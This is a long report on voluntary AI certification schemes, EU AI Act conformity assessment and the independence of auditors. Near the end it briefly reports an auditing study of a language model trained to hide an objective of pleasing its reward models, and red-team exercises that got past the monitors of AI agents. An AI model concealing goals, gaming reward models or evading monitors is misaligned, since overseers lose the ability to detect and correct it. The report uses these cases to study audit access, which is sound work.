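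Even AI Assurance covers only selected properties, so it matters who selects them. If the testers examined dirty images but did not measure the miss rate on clean ones, the certificate would not show that the system meets the 99% target. It would be sensible to test whatever the risk analysis identifies as most dangerous, even if the provider expects the system to do badly on it.

Hesse specifies no pass marks or period of validity. A single pass mark for both weld inspection and nursing advice would make little sense, so each certificate should include the threshold the auditors used. It should also list the system version and the updates it covers, because an expiry date alone would not show whether the network had been retrained.

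According to TÜV-Verband, companies can use the certificate to prove which quality and safety requirements their systems meet in a specific use. The weld manufacturer could advertise "AI Risk Coverage for weld inspection in carbon steel", but "TÜV-certified AI" would suggest much more than the auditors had found. For a high-risk system, the certificate would not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires.

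### What the pilots have made public

Three partners tested the programme: the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police, and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care). TÜV-Verband says the pilot phase was completed successfully. Hesse adds that the final criteria will draw on the pilot, so companies that plan to apply in 2027 should check which edition of the criteria the auditors will use.

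Piloting with these partners is a reasonable test of whether common criteria can work in very different organisations. But Hesse's report does not say which systems the partners submitted, which modules they chose, what faults the auditors found or whether every system passed. Without knowing which system the police submitted, readers can't judge how demanding that pilot was, because some police uses of AI are high-risk under the AI Act, while an office tool that summarises texts usually is not.

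"Successfully completed" could mean that the procedure worked, that all three systems passed, or both. Three passes would be weak evidence of anything. Even if the programme failed 30% of typical applicants, three chosen at random would all pass about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%), and pilot partners are volunteers who probably prepared well. A far more useful publication would be a short report on the faults the auditors found, the criteria that proved unworkable and the number of days each audit took. TÜV-Verband could publish this without revealing which partner had which fault.

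### MISSION KI: from values to ratings

The weld manufacturer also has a chatbot in its sales department. According to VDE (2025), AI systems with limited risk currently face only transparency duties under the AI Act. A company that wants to show more than legal compliance can use the voluntary quality standard from MISSION KI. Germany's digital ministry initiated this project, and acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, leads it. *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* lists PwC Germany, the TÜV AI.Lab, VDE, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and CertifAI as Fraunhofer IAIS's partners in the project.

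VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) presented the standard and an online portal for the assessment in November 2025. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as an evidence-based self-assessment for providers of AI systems below the high-risk threshold. It has six dimensions: data governance, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and AI-specific cybersecurity. The provider describes the system's use, analyses protection needs, rates the system, documents tests and other evidence, validates the findings, writes a report and then monitors the system. The first steps resemble those in Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue, which Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) had named as one basis for the work.

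The ratings come from a method called VCIO, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables. It breaks a value down into things an assessor can check. For the sales chatbot, the value might be transparency, and the criterion might be that customers know they are talking to a machine. The indicator would then be how the chatbot tells them, and the observables would be the possible answers, each with a rating. The ratings in this example are invented.

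| Rating | Observable |
|---|---|
| A | A notice before the first message and beside every answer |
| B | A notice before the first message only |
| C | A notice on a separate page that customers have to look for |
| D | No notice |

Two assessors who open the chatbot will almost certainly agree on the rating, but they might disagree if asked whether the chatbot was "transparent". The protection needs analysis sets the priorities. If customers could mistake the chatbot's answers for binding offers, for example, the manufacturer might insist on an A.

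The method works less well when the observable describes an activity. Suppose a chatbot earns an A for reliability if the company "regularly tests the answers". A company that checks five answers a month would qualify. If 10% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, the company would find no errors in 59% of months. A better observable would state how many answers the company must test and the highest error rate allowed.

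VDE published a specification of the method, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), without first releasing a draft. A consortium wrote it under rules that do not require the broad participation expected of a full standard. This process gets a method into use quickly, but it gave outsiders less chance to object to the levels.

A MISSION KI assessment ends in a report that shows how far the system meets the requirements and where the company could improve it, according to VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Companies can do the assessment themselves or pay VDE to guide them through it and document the results with them. Because VDE acts as an adviser, its involvement does not make the report a certificate.

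For a sales chatbot, this seems proportionate. A wrong answer about delivery times does little harm, and an independent audit might cost more than the chatbot saves. The manufacturer can show customers the report, and customers who doubt a rating can ask for the evidence behind it. But if nobody outside the company checks that evidence, customers still have to trust the manufacturer's claims, though the report makes them easier to read.

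### TRUSTED AI from Austria and CertifAIEd from the IEEE

TÜV AUSTRIA already certifies individual systems under its TRUSTED AI scheme. The audit catalogue has three pillars: secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection (TÜV AUSTRIA, 2025). The functional trustworthiness pillar uses the statistical tests on fresh samples described earlier.

This gives the scheme the clearest decision rule for performance of those discussed here, but its other pillars have no comparable rule. TÜV AUSTRIA lists nine audit categories for ethics, including fundamental rights and accessibility, and 14 for data protection, including data minimisation and the detection of breaches. An auditor can check whether a provider deletes personal data on time, but must judge whether a system respects human dignity, because no hypothesis test can establish this. A buyer should therefore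 ask which parts of the result come from measurement and which from the auditor's judgement.

Applicants can start at TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners in Linz and Hagenberg. (MISSION KI's AI centre in Kaiserslautern has the same name, as DFKI's *TrustifAI* shows.) APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the company, describes the steps from a first review through gap analysis and technical inspections to certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. In a gap analysis, experts list the requirements that the system does not yet meet. TRUSTIFAI's managing director, Michael Weberberger, says that companies need not wait for future certification programmes or finished standards. The release mentions "numerous projects" but does not give the number that ended in a certificate.

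The CertifAIEd mark comes from the IEEE, an international engineering association that also writes technical standards. The mark's ethical criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An IEEE-trained assessor first profiles the system and its use to determine which criteria apply. The company then supplies evidence, the assessor evaluates it, and a certifier reviews the assessment before the company may use the mark.

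The IEEE CertifAIEd assessment suits a program that screens job applicants better than one that looks for cracks in steel welds. For the screening program, the assessor could ask who is accountable for a rejection and how the provider checks for bias. The crack-detection program could do well on accountability and transparency and still miss one crack in ten. The IEEE also certifies individuals under the same name, so a buyer should check whether a supplier's claim refers to its product or to one of its employees.

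### Do people want these certificates?

The most recent figures come from a survey that TÜV-Verband commissioned from the polling company forsa. According to Hesse, 73% of a representative sample of 1,009 people aged 16 or over considered voluntary certifications and quality seals from independent bodies important. The margin of sampling error is about three percentage points in either direction.

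*TÜV-KI-Studie 2026* (Neiss, 2026) reports that 55% of respondents trusted independent testing organisations *most* to check the safety of AI systems reliably, while 6% trusted manufacturers most. The 55% includes anyone who trusts both but trusts testing organisations a little more. The figures do not show that the 94% who did not choose manufacturers distrust them, or that a majority considers today's tests good enough.

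TÜV-Verband's members sell certification, so they benefit from such results. The sponsor also decides what to ask about, though that doesn't make the answers false. Respondents can easily call a seal important when the question mentions no price, and the survey's other results suggest that people don't always act on what they say. Some 85% of respondents had fairly or very serious concerns about giving personal data to AI services, yet 30% of AI users had already shared personal or confidential information with one. Concerns do seem to have some effect, since 61% of users had avoided certain services or functions because of data protection.

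Support was strongest for compulsory checks. Neiss reports that 94% favoured mandatory independent tests before risky systems go into use, and 91% wanted new tests after major changes or updates. These figures are hard to compare directly with the 73%, which did not refer only to risky systems, but they suggest that many people want the law to require checks. A voluntary programme cannot reach companies that do not want to be checked.

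The survey also covered the general public, whereas business customers will often decide whether a certificate is worth paying for. VDE lists customer trust, market success, preparation for future rules, lower liability risks and protection of the manufacturer's reputation as benefits of an assessment. These benefits are plausible, but VDE sells assessments, so better evidence would be tenders that require a certificate, insurers that lower premiums for certified systems, or companies that voluntarily renew their certificates.

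### Too many labels

The joint programme enters a market where individual TÜV companies already have their own marks.

| Scheme | Object | Basis | What the holder can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint TÜV programme | A system in a specific use | Documents, site visits or tests, depending on the module | The system meets the module's requirements in that use |
| MISSION KI | A system below the high-risk threshold | The company's own ratings and evidence | The ratings in the report |
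| TRUSTED AI | A system in a defined domain | Statistical tests and an audit of development, ethics and data protection | The system meets the catalogue's requirements in that domain |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A system in a specific use | An assessor's review of evidence | The system meets the ethics criteria that apply to it |
| TÜV SÜD test mark | A low-risk AI product | A test programme for the application | The product meets that programme's requirements |
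| TÜV SÜD certificate for the AI Act | An AI product | Technical documentation and conformity with the Act | The product meets some or all of the general technical requirements |
| TÜV Saarland seal | An AI application | Requirements based on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act | The application meets the published requirements |

Some of this variety is useful. TÜV SÜD names energy-saving automatic sliding doors and driverless warehouse transport vehicles as first uses for its test mark. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* reports that the test programmes consider energy efficiency, robustness, data handling and functional safety. A test designed for doors can measure how much heat a building loses, which is irrelevant to a chatbot.

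When several labels could apply to the same product, a provider can apply to the easiest scheme or try one after another. If a poor system had a 20% chance of passing each of four schemes, and the results were independent, it would have a 59% chance of passing at least one. The provider would display that mark and not mention any failed attempts. In practice, the results would not be fully independent, because a serious fault might show up in every audit, but trying several schemes would still improve the provider's chances.

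Common TÜV criteria make it harder for applicants to shop around among the TÜV companies, if auditors interpret the criteria in the same way. The criteria will help buyers less if each company also keeps its own AI mark, because the joint programme would then give buyers one more label to learn. Scheme operators could also ask applicants to disclose earlier refusals, much as insurers ask about previous claims.

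### What a mark seems to promise

In everyday German, "TÜV" means the compulsory car inspection, and drivers know that every car has to pass the same list of checks. The AI marks use the same three letters for voluntary audits that vary widely in depth, so a customer who sees them on a chatbot may well assume that it has met a fixed minimum standard.

Advertising can encourage this. According to the flyer for TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), the seal shows that a company takes responsibility for the safe, transparent and trustworthy use of AI. The first of the published test requirements are much more basic. The product must be an AI system and must not be a practice that the law forbids. Other requirements concern transparency, such as information about third-party involvement. TÜV Saarland deserves credit for publishing its requirements, because buyers can compare them with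 the flyer, though few shoppers will.

The certificate for the AI Act has a similar problem. TÜV SÜD (2025) says the certificate confirms compliance with "some or all" of the general technical requirements, so two products with the same kind of certificate could have passed quite different audits. The company states clearly in its PresseBox release that the certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to use the CE mark.

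Hesse replies to this objection that a certificate has to show what the auditors examined, and that no certificate can guarantee error-free AI. This works for professional buyers, who can read the annexes. But a nursing-home resident will see only the logo, so the mark on a consumer product should itself state the certificate's limits. For the weld network, one line would be enough: "Version 2.3, carbon steel 8 to 20 mm, tested for missed cracks and dirty detectors, March 2027."

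### Schemes that pass nearly everyone

Critics also suspect that voluntary schemes rarely reject applicants, since applicants are paying customers. Neither Hesse's report on the joint programme nor TRUSTIFAI's press release gives a failure rate. These figures would be useful, though a high pass rate can have causes other than leniency.

Suppose 100 companies apply to a strict scheme, and 60 of their systems are not good enough. After a gap analysis reveals the faults, 50 of the 60 companies repair their systems, eight withdraw, and two go ahead regardless and fail. The final audit passes 90 of the remaining 92 systems, or 98%. The scheme has improved 50 systems and kept ten bad ones from getting a certificate. A lax scheme that only checks whether the paperwork is complete might have the same pass rate and achieve nothing.

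Schemes should therefore publish the numbers of applications, withdrawals and refusals, and the number of serious faults that companies repaired before the final audit. These totals can be published without identifying anyone, so confidentiality can be maintained. Small schemes could wait until they have enough cases to keep the totals anonymous.

Decoys would be a more direct test. The owner of a scheme could send its certifiers a weld-inspection system with a known fault, such as a test set that shows the same seams as the training data. If only four out of ten certifiers noticed, buyers would know that the mark offers little protection against this mistake. The certifiers would have to agree to such checks in advance without knowing which applicant was the decoy. Somebody would also have to pay for the audits, but the expense would be modest for a scheme with many certifiers and thousands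 of certificates.

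## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

These labels are voluntary, but the AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. Most providers of stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will carry out this assessment themselves, without having to involve an outside auditor.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

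The product route has two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The listed laws cover products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and pressure equipment. If the weld manufacturer built a network into its vessels to open a relief valve when the pressure rose too high, it would be a safety component. The weld inspection network probably isn't one, because it is a factory tool.

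The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems with no bearing on safety are excluded, and an outside assessment that a product needs solely because of radio interference no longer counts.

The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and social benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The amendment did not change this list. Among face recognition systems, a camera that picks out banned fans in a stadium crowd is high-risk, but an airport gate that just checks whether a traveller matches the passport photograph probably isn't, because Annex III excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity.

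The Commission has also released draft guidelines on classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they cover the role of human oversight and the treatment of complex or interconnected systems.

### From classification to the CE mark

Suppose the weld manufacturer turns its ranking of welders into a product and sells it to other plants. The software rates each welder by the share of their seams that the network flags.

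Annex III lists the evaluation of workers' performance as a high-risk use. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare a human's assessment. The manufacturer can't use this exemption, because rating people by their work is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Using the software only in its own plant would not exempt the manufacturer either, since the Act treats putting a system into service for one's own use like supplying it to a customer.

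**Requirements.** The manufacturer must manage risks, check its data, write the technical documentation and build in logging. It must give customers instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system.

The internal control procedure in Annex VI then requires the manufacturer to verify that its quality management system meets the Act, that the technical documentation shows a compliant product, and that development and the monitoring plan match the documentation. If false alarms on thick steel put some welders at a disadvantage, a careful internal check would find this, but Annex VI does not require the checker to be independent of the team that built the software.

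**Declaration, registration and mark.** The manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and registers itself and the product in an EU database. It then adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number follows the mark. A CE mark without a number means only that the manufacturer declares the product compliant, though many buyers will probably mistake it for outside approval.

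A provider that claims the exemption for low-risk uses must document its reasons and still register the system. Since the amendment, the database entry no longer has to summarise those reasons, so an outsider can see which exemption the provider claims but must ask the authorities whether the claim is sound.

### When a notified body has to assess the system

Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. These are systems for remote identification, categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. Their providers may still choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's technical requirements, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in place of those standards.

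No such standards are available yet. The one harmonised standard published under the Act covers quality management, not accuracy or data. If the rules applied today, the maker of the stadium camera would therefore have to go to a notified body and follow Annex VII.

The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. For the stadium camera, the body might ask for pictures from rainy evening matches and measure how often the system mistakes an ordinary fan for a banned one.

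If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that is valid for up to four years and can be extended after a reassessment. The body also periodically audits the provider's quality management system. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

When a biometric system is meant for police, migration or asylum authorities and needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a notified body. The amendment adds another exception for certain systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need, but it must entrust the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays for it.

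For the other seven areas of Annex III, the Act prescribes internal control. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the amendment rewrote the rule for regulated products but not this one. The preamble to the original Act attributes the choice to the limited experience of professional certifiers, whose background is in product safety. A lift inspector, for example, has no established method for deciding whether a recruitment tool is fair. The preamble limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", and the Commission can later extend such assessment to the other areas.

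### AI in products that already have their own rules

An app that assesses photographs of moles is a medical device, and software of this kind normally needs assessment by a notified body under medical device law. The same body also checks the AI Act's requirements, without a separate procedure, and the result is one declaration of conformity.

The amended Article 43 requires this assessment to include the provider's quality management system under the AI Act, with later surveillance. The original text applied only the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation.

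Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards. Two sentences in Article 43 appear to conflict on this option. Under one, the manufacturer may use it only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the Act's technical requirements. Under the other, classifying a product as high-risk AI does not affect the choice of procedure. Together, they seem to mean that the presence of AI alone never requires an outside assessor, but that a manufacturer assessing its own product must apply AI standards as well as product standards. A manufacturer would be wise to get this confirmed before relying on it.

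The amendment moved machinery to the part of Annex I that also contains cars and aircraft, where the AI requirements take effect through each product's own legislation. The Commission must add these requirements to machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the AI Act's harmonised standards will serve in their place.

| System | Assessor | Rules apply from |
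|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, in seven of the eight Annex III areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone, biometric | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product such as a medical device or lift | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |
| Part of a machine | Whoever assesses the machine under machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

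### Why the dates moved

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. The amendment postponed them by 16 and 12 months, respectively. The European Union's two main reasons, given in the amendment's preamble, were delays in the standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Companies would have had to comply without the technical guidance they had expected and, for some systems, without an assessor to apply to.

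In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay under which the rules would start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the current dates. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. These are easier for companies to plan for, but the rules will now apply even if the standards are still missing.

### How a standard turns a legal duty into a technical one

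The Act requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and data to be "sufficiently representative". Engineers can't test for either until someone specifies what to measure and how. Since 1985, EU product law has usually left such details to harmonised standards.

The Commission first asks the European standards organisations for a standard. For AI, the work falls to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, where experts draft the text and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who complies with a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The Commission points out in its request to CEN and CENELEC that this presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard, or the relevant part of it, covers.

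If the weld manufacturer follows the quality management standard when it develops the software that rates welders, an authority has to presume that its quality management complies, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The manufacturer still has to show by other means that the ratings are accurate and the data suitable. Standards are voluntary, so the manufacturer could ignore all of them and explain its own solution, but it would then have to persuade the authority on every point.

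Under the amendment, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

### The state of the standards

JTC 21 has missed two deadlines for the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission first wanted them by April 2025 and then by August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard, and the rest were still in development.

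| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development; draft submitted for comment, dated May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |
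| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, formerly the draft prEN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision made it applicable on 14 October.

*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for the management systems of AI providers in any sector. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard therefore cannot sensibly set a detection rate for cracks.

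The same difficulty affects the drafts on technical subjects. The dataset draft is the most measurable because of its planned metrics, but a provider may have to calculate how far its data differ from the population without being told how large a difference is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to leave its thresholds largely to providers too. Numerical thresholds are more likely to come from later standards for particular products, where experts can agree on the harm that a missed tumour or a stuck lift door would cause.

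### The German authorities

Every EU country needs a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems after they are on sale. Germany missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. The federal cabinet approved an implementing bill (KI-MIG) in February 2026.

The bill gives the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and railways. It would supervise most stand-alone AI systems and act as notifying authority. BaFin, the financial regulator, would supervise AI in banking and insurance, and authorities that already oversee products such as medical devices would supervise the AI inside them. Manufacturers of those products would not have to deal with a second regulator for their AI, but a company that sells both a recruitment tool and a medical skin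 app would have two regulators.

Accreditation and notification are separate steps. Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, first accredits a testing company. The notifying authority then reports the company to the Commission and the other EU countries. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it has proved its competence in another way. The company may issue certificates under the Act only after this period.

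DEKRA was reportedly the first body to gain accreditation for biometric AI systems, in March 2026. Accreditation alone would not entitle it to assess the stadium camera for the CE mark. The manufacturer should check whether the body is listed in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies, and for which types of system.

The amendment introduced codes for these types. Some refer to the product or biometric use, and others to the technology, such as image processing, text processing and generative AI. AI agents fall under "emerging" technologies. A body that knows image recognition well may therefore not be allowed to assess an agent.

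Bodies that already assess regulated products such as medical devices and lifts may check AI requirements under their existing notification, if the authorities have assessed their independence and competence for this. They must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where product law provides for it, they can submit a single application for designation under both that law and the AI Act.

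### What compliance costs

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, puts the extra cost of compliance for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes this estimate to the Commission. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it published much lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of at most €14,500. The estimates may cover different duties or different systems, so the higher one is not a reliable basis for a budget without the Commission document behind it.

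Any per-system cost figure is also misleading for small companies. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A company with 20 high-risk systems could spread this over all of them, at €9,650 to €16,500 each, but a start-up with one product would bear the full amount.

Defenders of the Act can point to two savings, but neither makes the tests cheaper. They can say that many companies already have a quality management system they can extend, and that the amendment lets smaller firms keep their quality management proportionate to their size and use a shorter form for the documentation. If a cracked test weld cost €100 to make and cut open, an invented but modest price, the smallest test of the weld network would need 299 welds whatever the company's size and cost €29,900, more than the lower end of Mills's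 range.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of harmonised standards. It argued that the public should know who writes these standards because they are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice has held. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' interests and the minutes of meetings.

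In its reply, the European Commission stressed that it supervises the standards work. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. Parliament and EU countries can object to a standard even after it has been cited. But the Commission said that it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content if the standard follows the law and the proper procedure.

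Industry writes the standards with input from consumer representatives. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start. Including companies makes sense because people who have never built an AI system would struggle to write workable test procedures. Still, one consumer group among many company experts may have little influence on the result.

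The Commission's weakest point is the experts' affiliations. When the campaigners asked for a list, its officials answered that they held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to. Without such a list, the Commission can't refute the charge that a few companies dominate. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the development of these standards becomes more transparent. Publishing the affiliations would be an easy first step. It would not change any requirement, but readers could see whether the companies that must meet a threshold had also argued for leaving it open.

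### Relying on providers to assess themselves

A provider that assesses its own system can set itself easy targets, and no outsider has to approve them before the system goes on sale.

The Act relies on later checks to discourage this. Authorities can demand the documentation, and the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small companies and small mid-caps). The deterrent effect depends heavily on how often authorities inspect. If they examined one in 200 registered systems each year, chosen at random, a system would have a 2.5% chance of being inspected over five years on the market. Complaints and accidents would lead them to some of the worst cases sooner.

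Failures are easier to detect in products than in decisions about people. When a pressure vessel bursts, the failure is obvious and is investigated, but a good applicant whom a recruitment tool rejects usually never learns that the tool made a mistake. Self-assessment is therefore least convincing in areas such as employment, education and social benefits, where the Act prescribes it.

Requiring notified bodies to assess all these systems at once would probably fail, because the bodies would have too few experts and no agreed pass marks. The Commission could begin with large employers' recruitment tools, which affect many people and are similar enough to allow common tests. It could also have independent testers check a random sample of self-assessed systems in each area and publish the failure rate. If nearly all passed, there would be less reason to pay for outside assessments.

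### What the delay has achieved

Critics say the postponement gave more time but did not solve the problem that caused it. The pace of the first standard offers a rough test. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft on quality management, is dated October 2025, and the Commission cited the finished standard a year later. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. At the same pace, the Commission would cite it around May 2027, seven months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. A draft that reached this stage only in early 2027 would be cited after those rules apply.

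The delay will probably help with risk management, but it may not be enough for accuracy, data or cybersecurity if those drafts take longer. Even a standard cited in November 2027 would be of little use to a company that had to finish its tests by then. The amendment should also make it easier to designate notified bodies, through the single application and the codes. But it did not give JTC 21 a new way to settle the hard questions, such as how accurate a system must be.

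The postponement also delays protection for the people these systems assess. A recruitment tool that screens 1,000 applicants a month will screen 16,000 in the additional 16 months before its provider has to meet the requirements. A tool already on the market by then can remain exempt for longer unless its design changes significantly.

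## Who audits: independence, access and competence

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, so whoever finds a fault will often work for the company that has to pay for it. Suppose an engineer at the weld plant discovers, a week before a large delivery, that the network misses 2% of cracks instead of 1%. The production manager would prefer a different result, and the engineer may need that manager's support for a promotion. An outside auditor doesn't report to the manager but still depends on a client, and a public authority answers to a government.

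### Who pays the auditor

| Auditor | Conflict of interest | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | Its staff depend on the company for pay and promotion | It reports to the board, not to the managers it examines |
| Outside firm that the company chooses and pays | A strict verdict may lose the client | Fixed fees, no advisory work for the same client, random re-checks by someone else |
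| State authority, or a firm it commissions | The state may want a domestic company to succeed, or may use the system itself | Legal independence and published findings |

Banks and listed companies have long had internal audit departments. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how developers of the most capable models could set one up. It would examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and the protection of model weights) and the rules on who may stop a release. Findings about a model go out of date fastest because new versions and new attacks keep appearing. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. But the board is also part of the company, so this mainly helps directors who want to know the truth, and customers seldom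 see the reports.

An outside firm has a financial incentive to pass a bad system if failing it would lose the client. Suppose the firm earns €10,000 a year from the weld plant and expects to keep it as a client for five years. Passing a bad system then protects €50,000 in fees. If discovery would cost the firm €500,000, a dishonest pass is profitable when the chance of discovery is below 10%. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from advising the clients they certify, which removes consulting income as an incentive but leaves the audit fee.

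Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested ways to make pollution audits more reliable in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own auditors. In an experiment with nearly 500 plants, published in 2013, they assigned auditors to half of the plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as compliant, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions. An AI auditor who depends on the client's fee is under the same pressure to report favorable results, though the fairness of a hiring tool is harder to measure again than smoke.

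If the state chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor does not need to please the company. But the authority that assesses a face recognition system may belong to the same government as the police who want to use it. Even an independent authority can have too few experts to find a system's problems.

### What each kind of access can show

Even an honest auditor can only draw the conclusions that the available evidence supports.

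| Access | What the auditor of the weld system could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The network flags 99% of cracks in a fresh sample | Whether a hidden mark makes it overlook cracks |
| Internal documents | According to the records, the plant set its target before the test | Whether the records are true and complete |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors on the night shift ignore some alarms | How often they do so |
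| Model weights and training data | Someone labelled 300 cracked images as sound, and attacks on the network show how it fails | How people use the system |

An experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the difference between query access and full access. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, giving answers that the scoring models used in training would rate highly. Four teams then looked for the objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to measure the value of access, and the fourth might have succeeded with better luck. The result is still consistent with the weld example, where an auditor who can only submit images would have to guess the attacker's mark.

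Documents can show where a company's public account differs from its private one. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its first review, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR had access to five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

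*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to two.

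A document reviewer depends on what the company has written down. Testing a working system can reveal faults the company does not know about. METR lists two three-week exercises in which outsiders tried to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### Two audits in practice

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* presents a prototype that combines documents, interviews and technical evidence, and rates each lifecycle stage from 1 to 4. It includes a table of responsibilities, the rating scheme, a report template and interview questions for each group, including end users and people affected by the system, whom auditors easily forget.

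The researchers tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experienced practitioners. They concluded that the method works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system, but they call this early evidence and want larger and longer studies. Their caution is justified because the people who designed the method also applied it, and the six practitioners could only judge how well it seemed to work. A stronger test would plant several faults in one system and compare what two independent teams find.

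Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to select staff to have a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. US authorities traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

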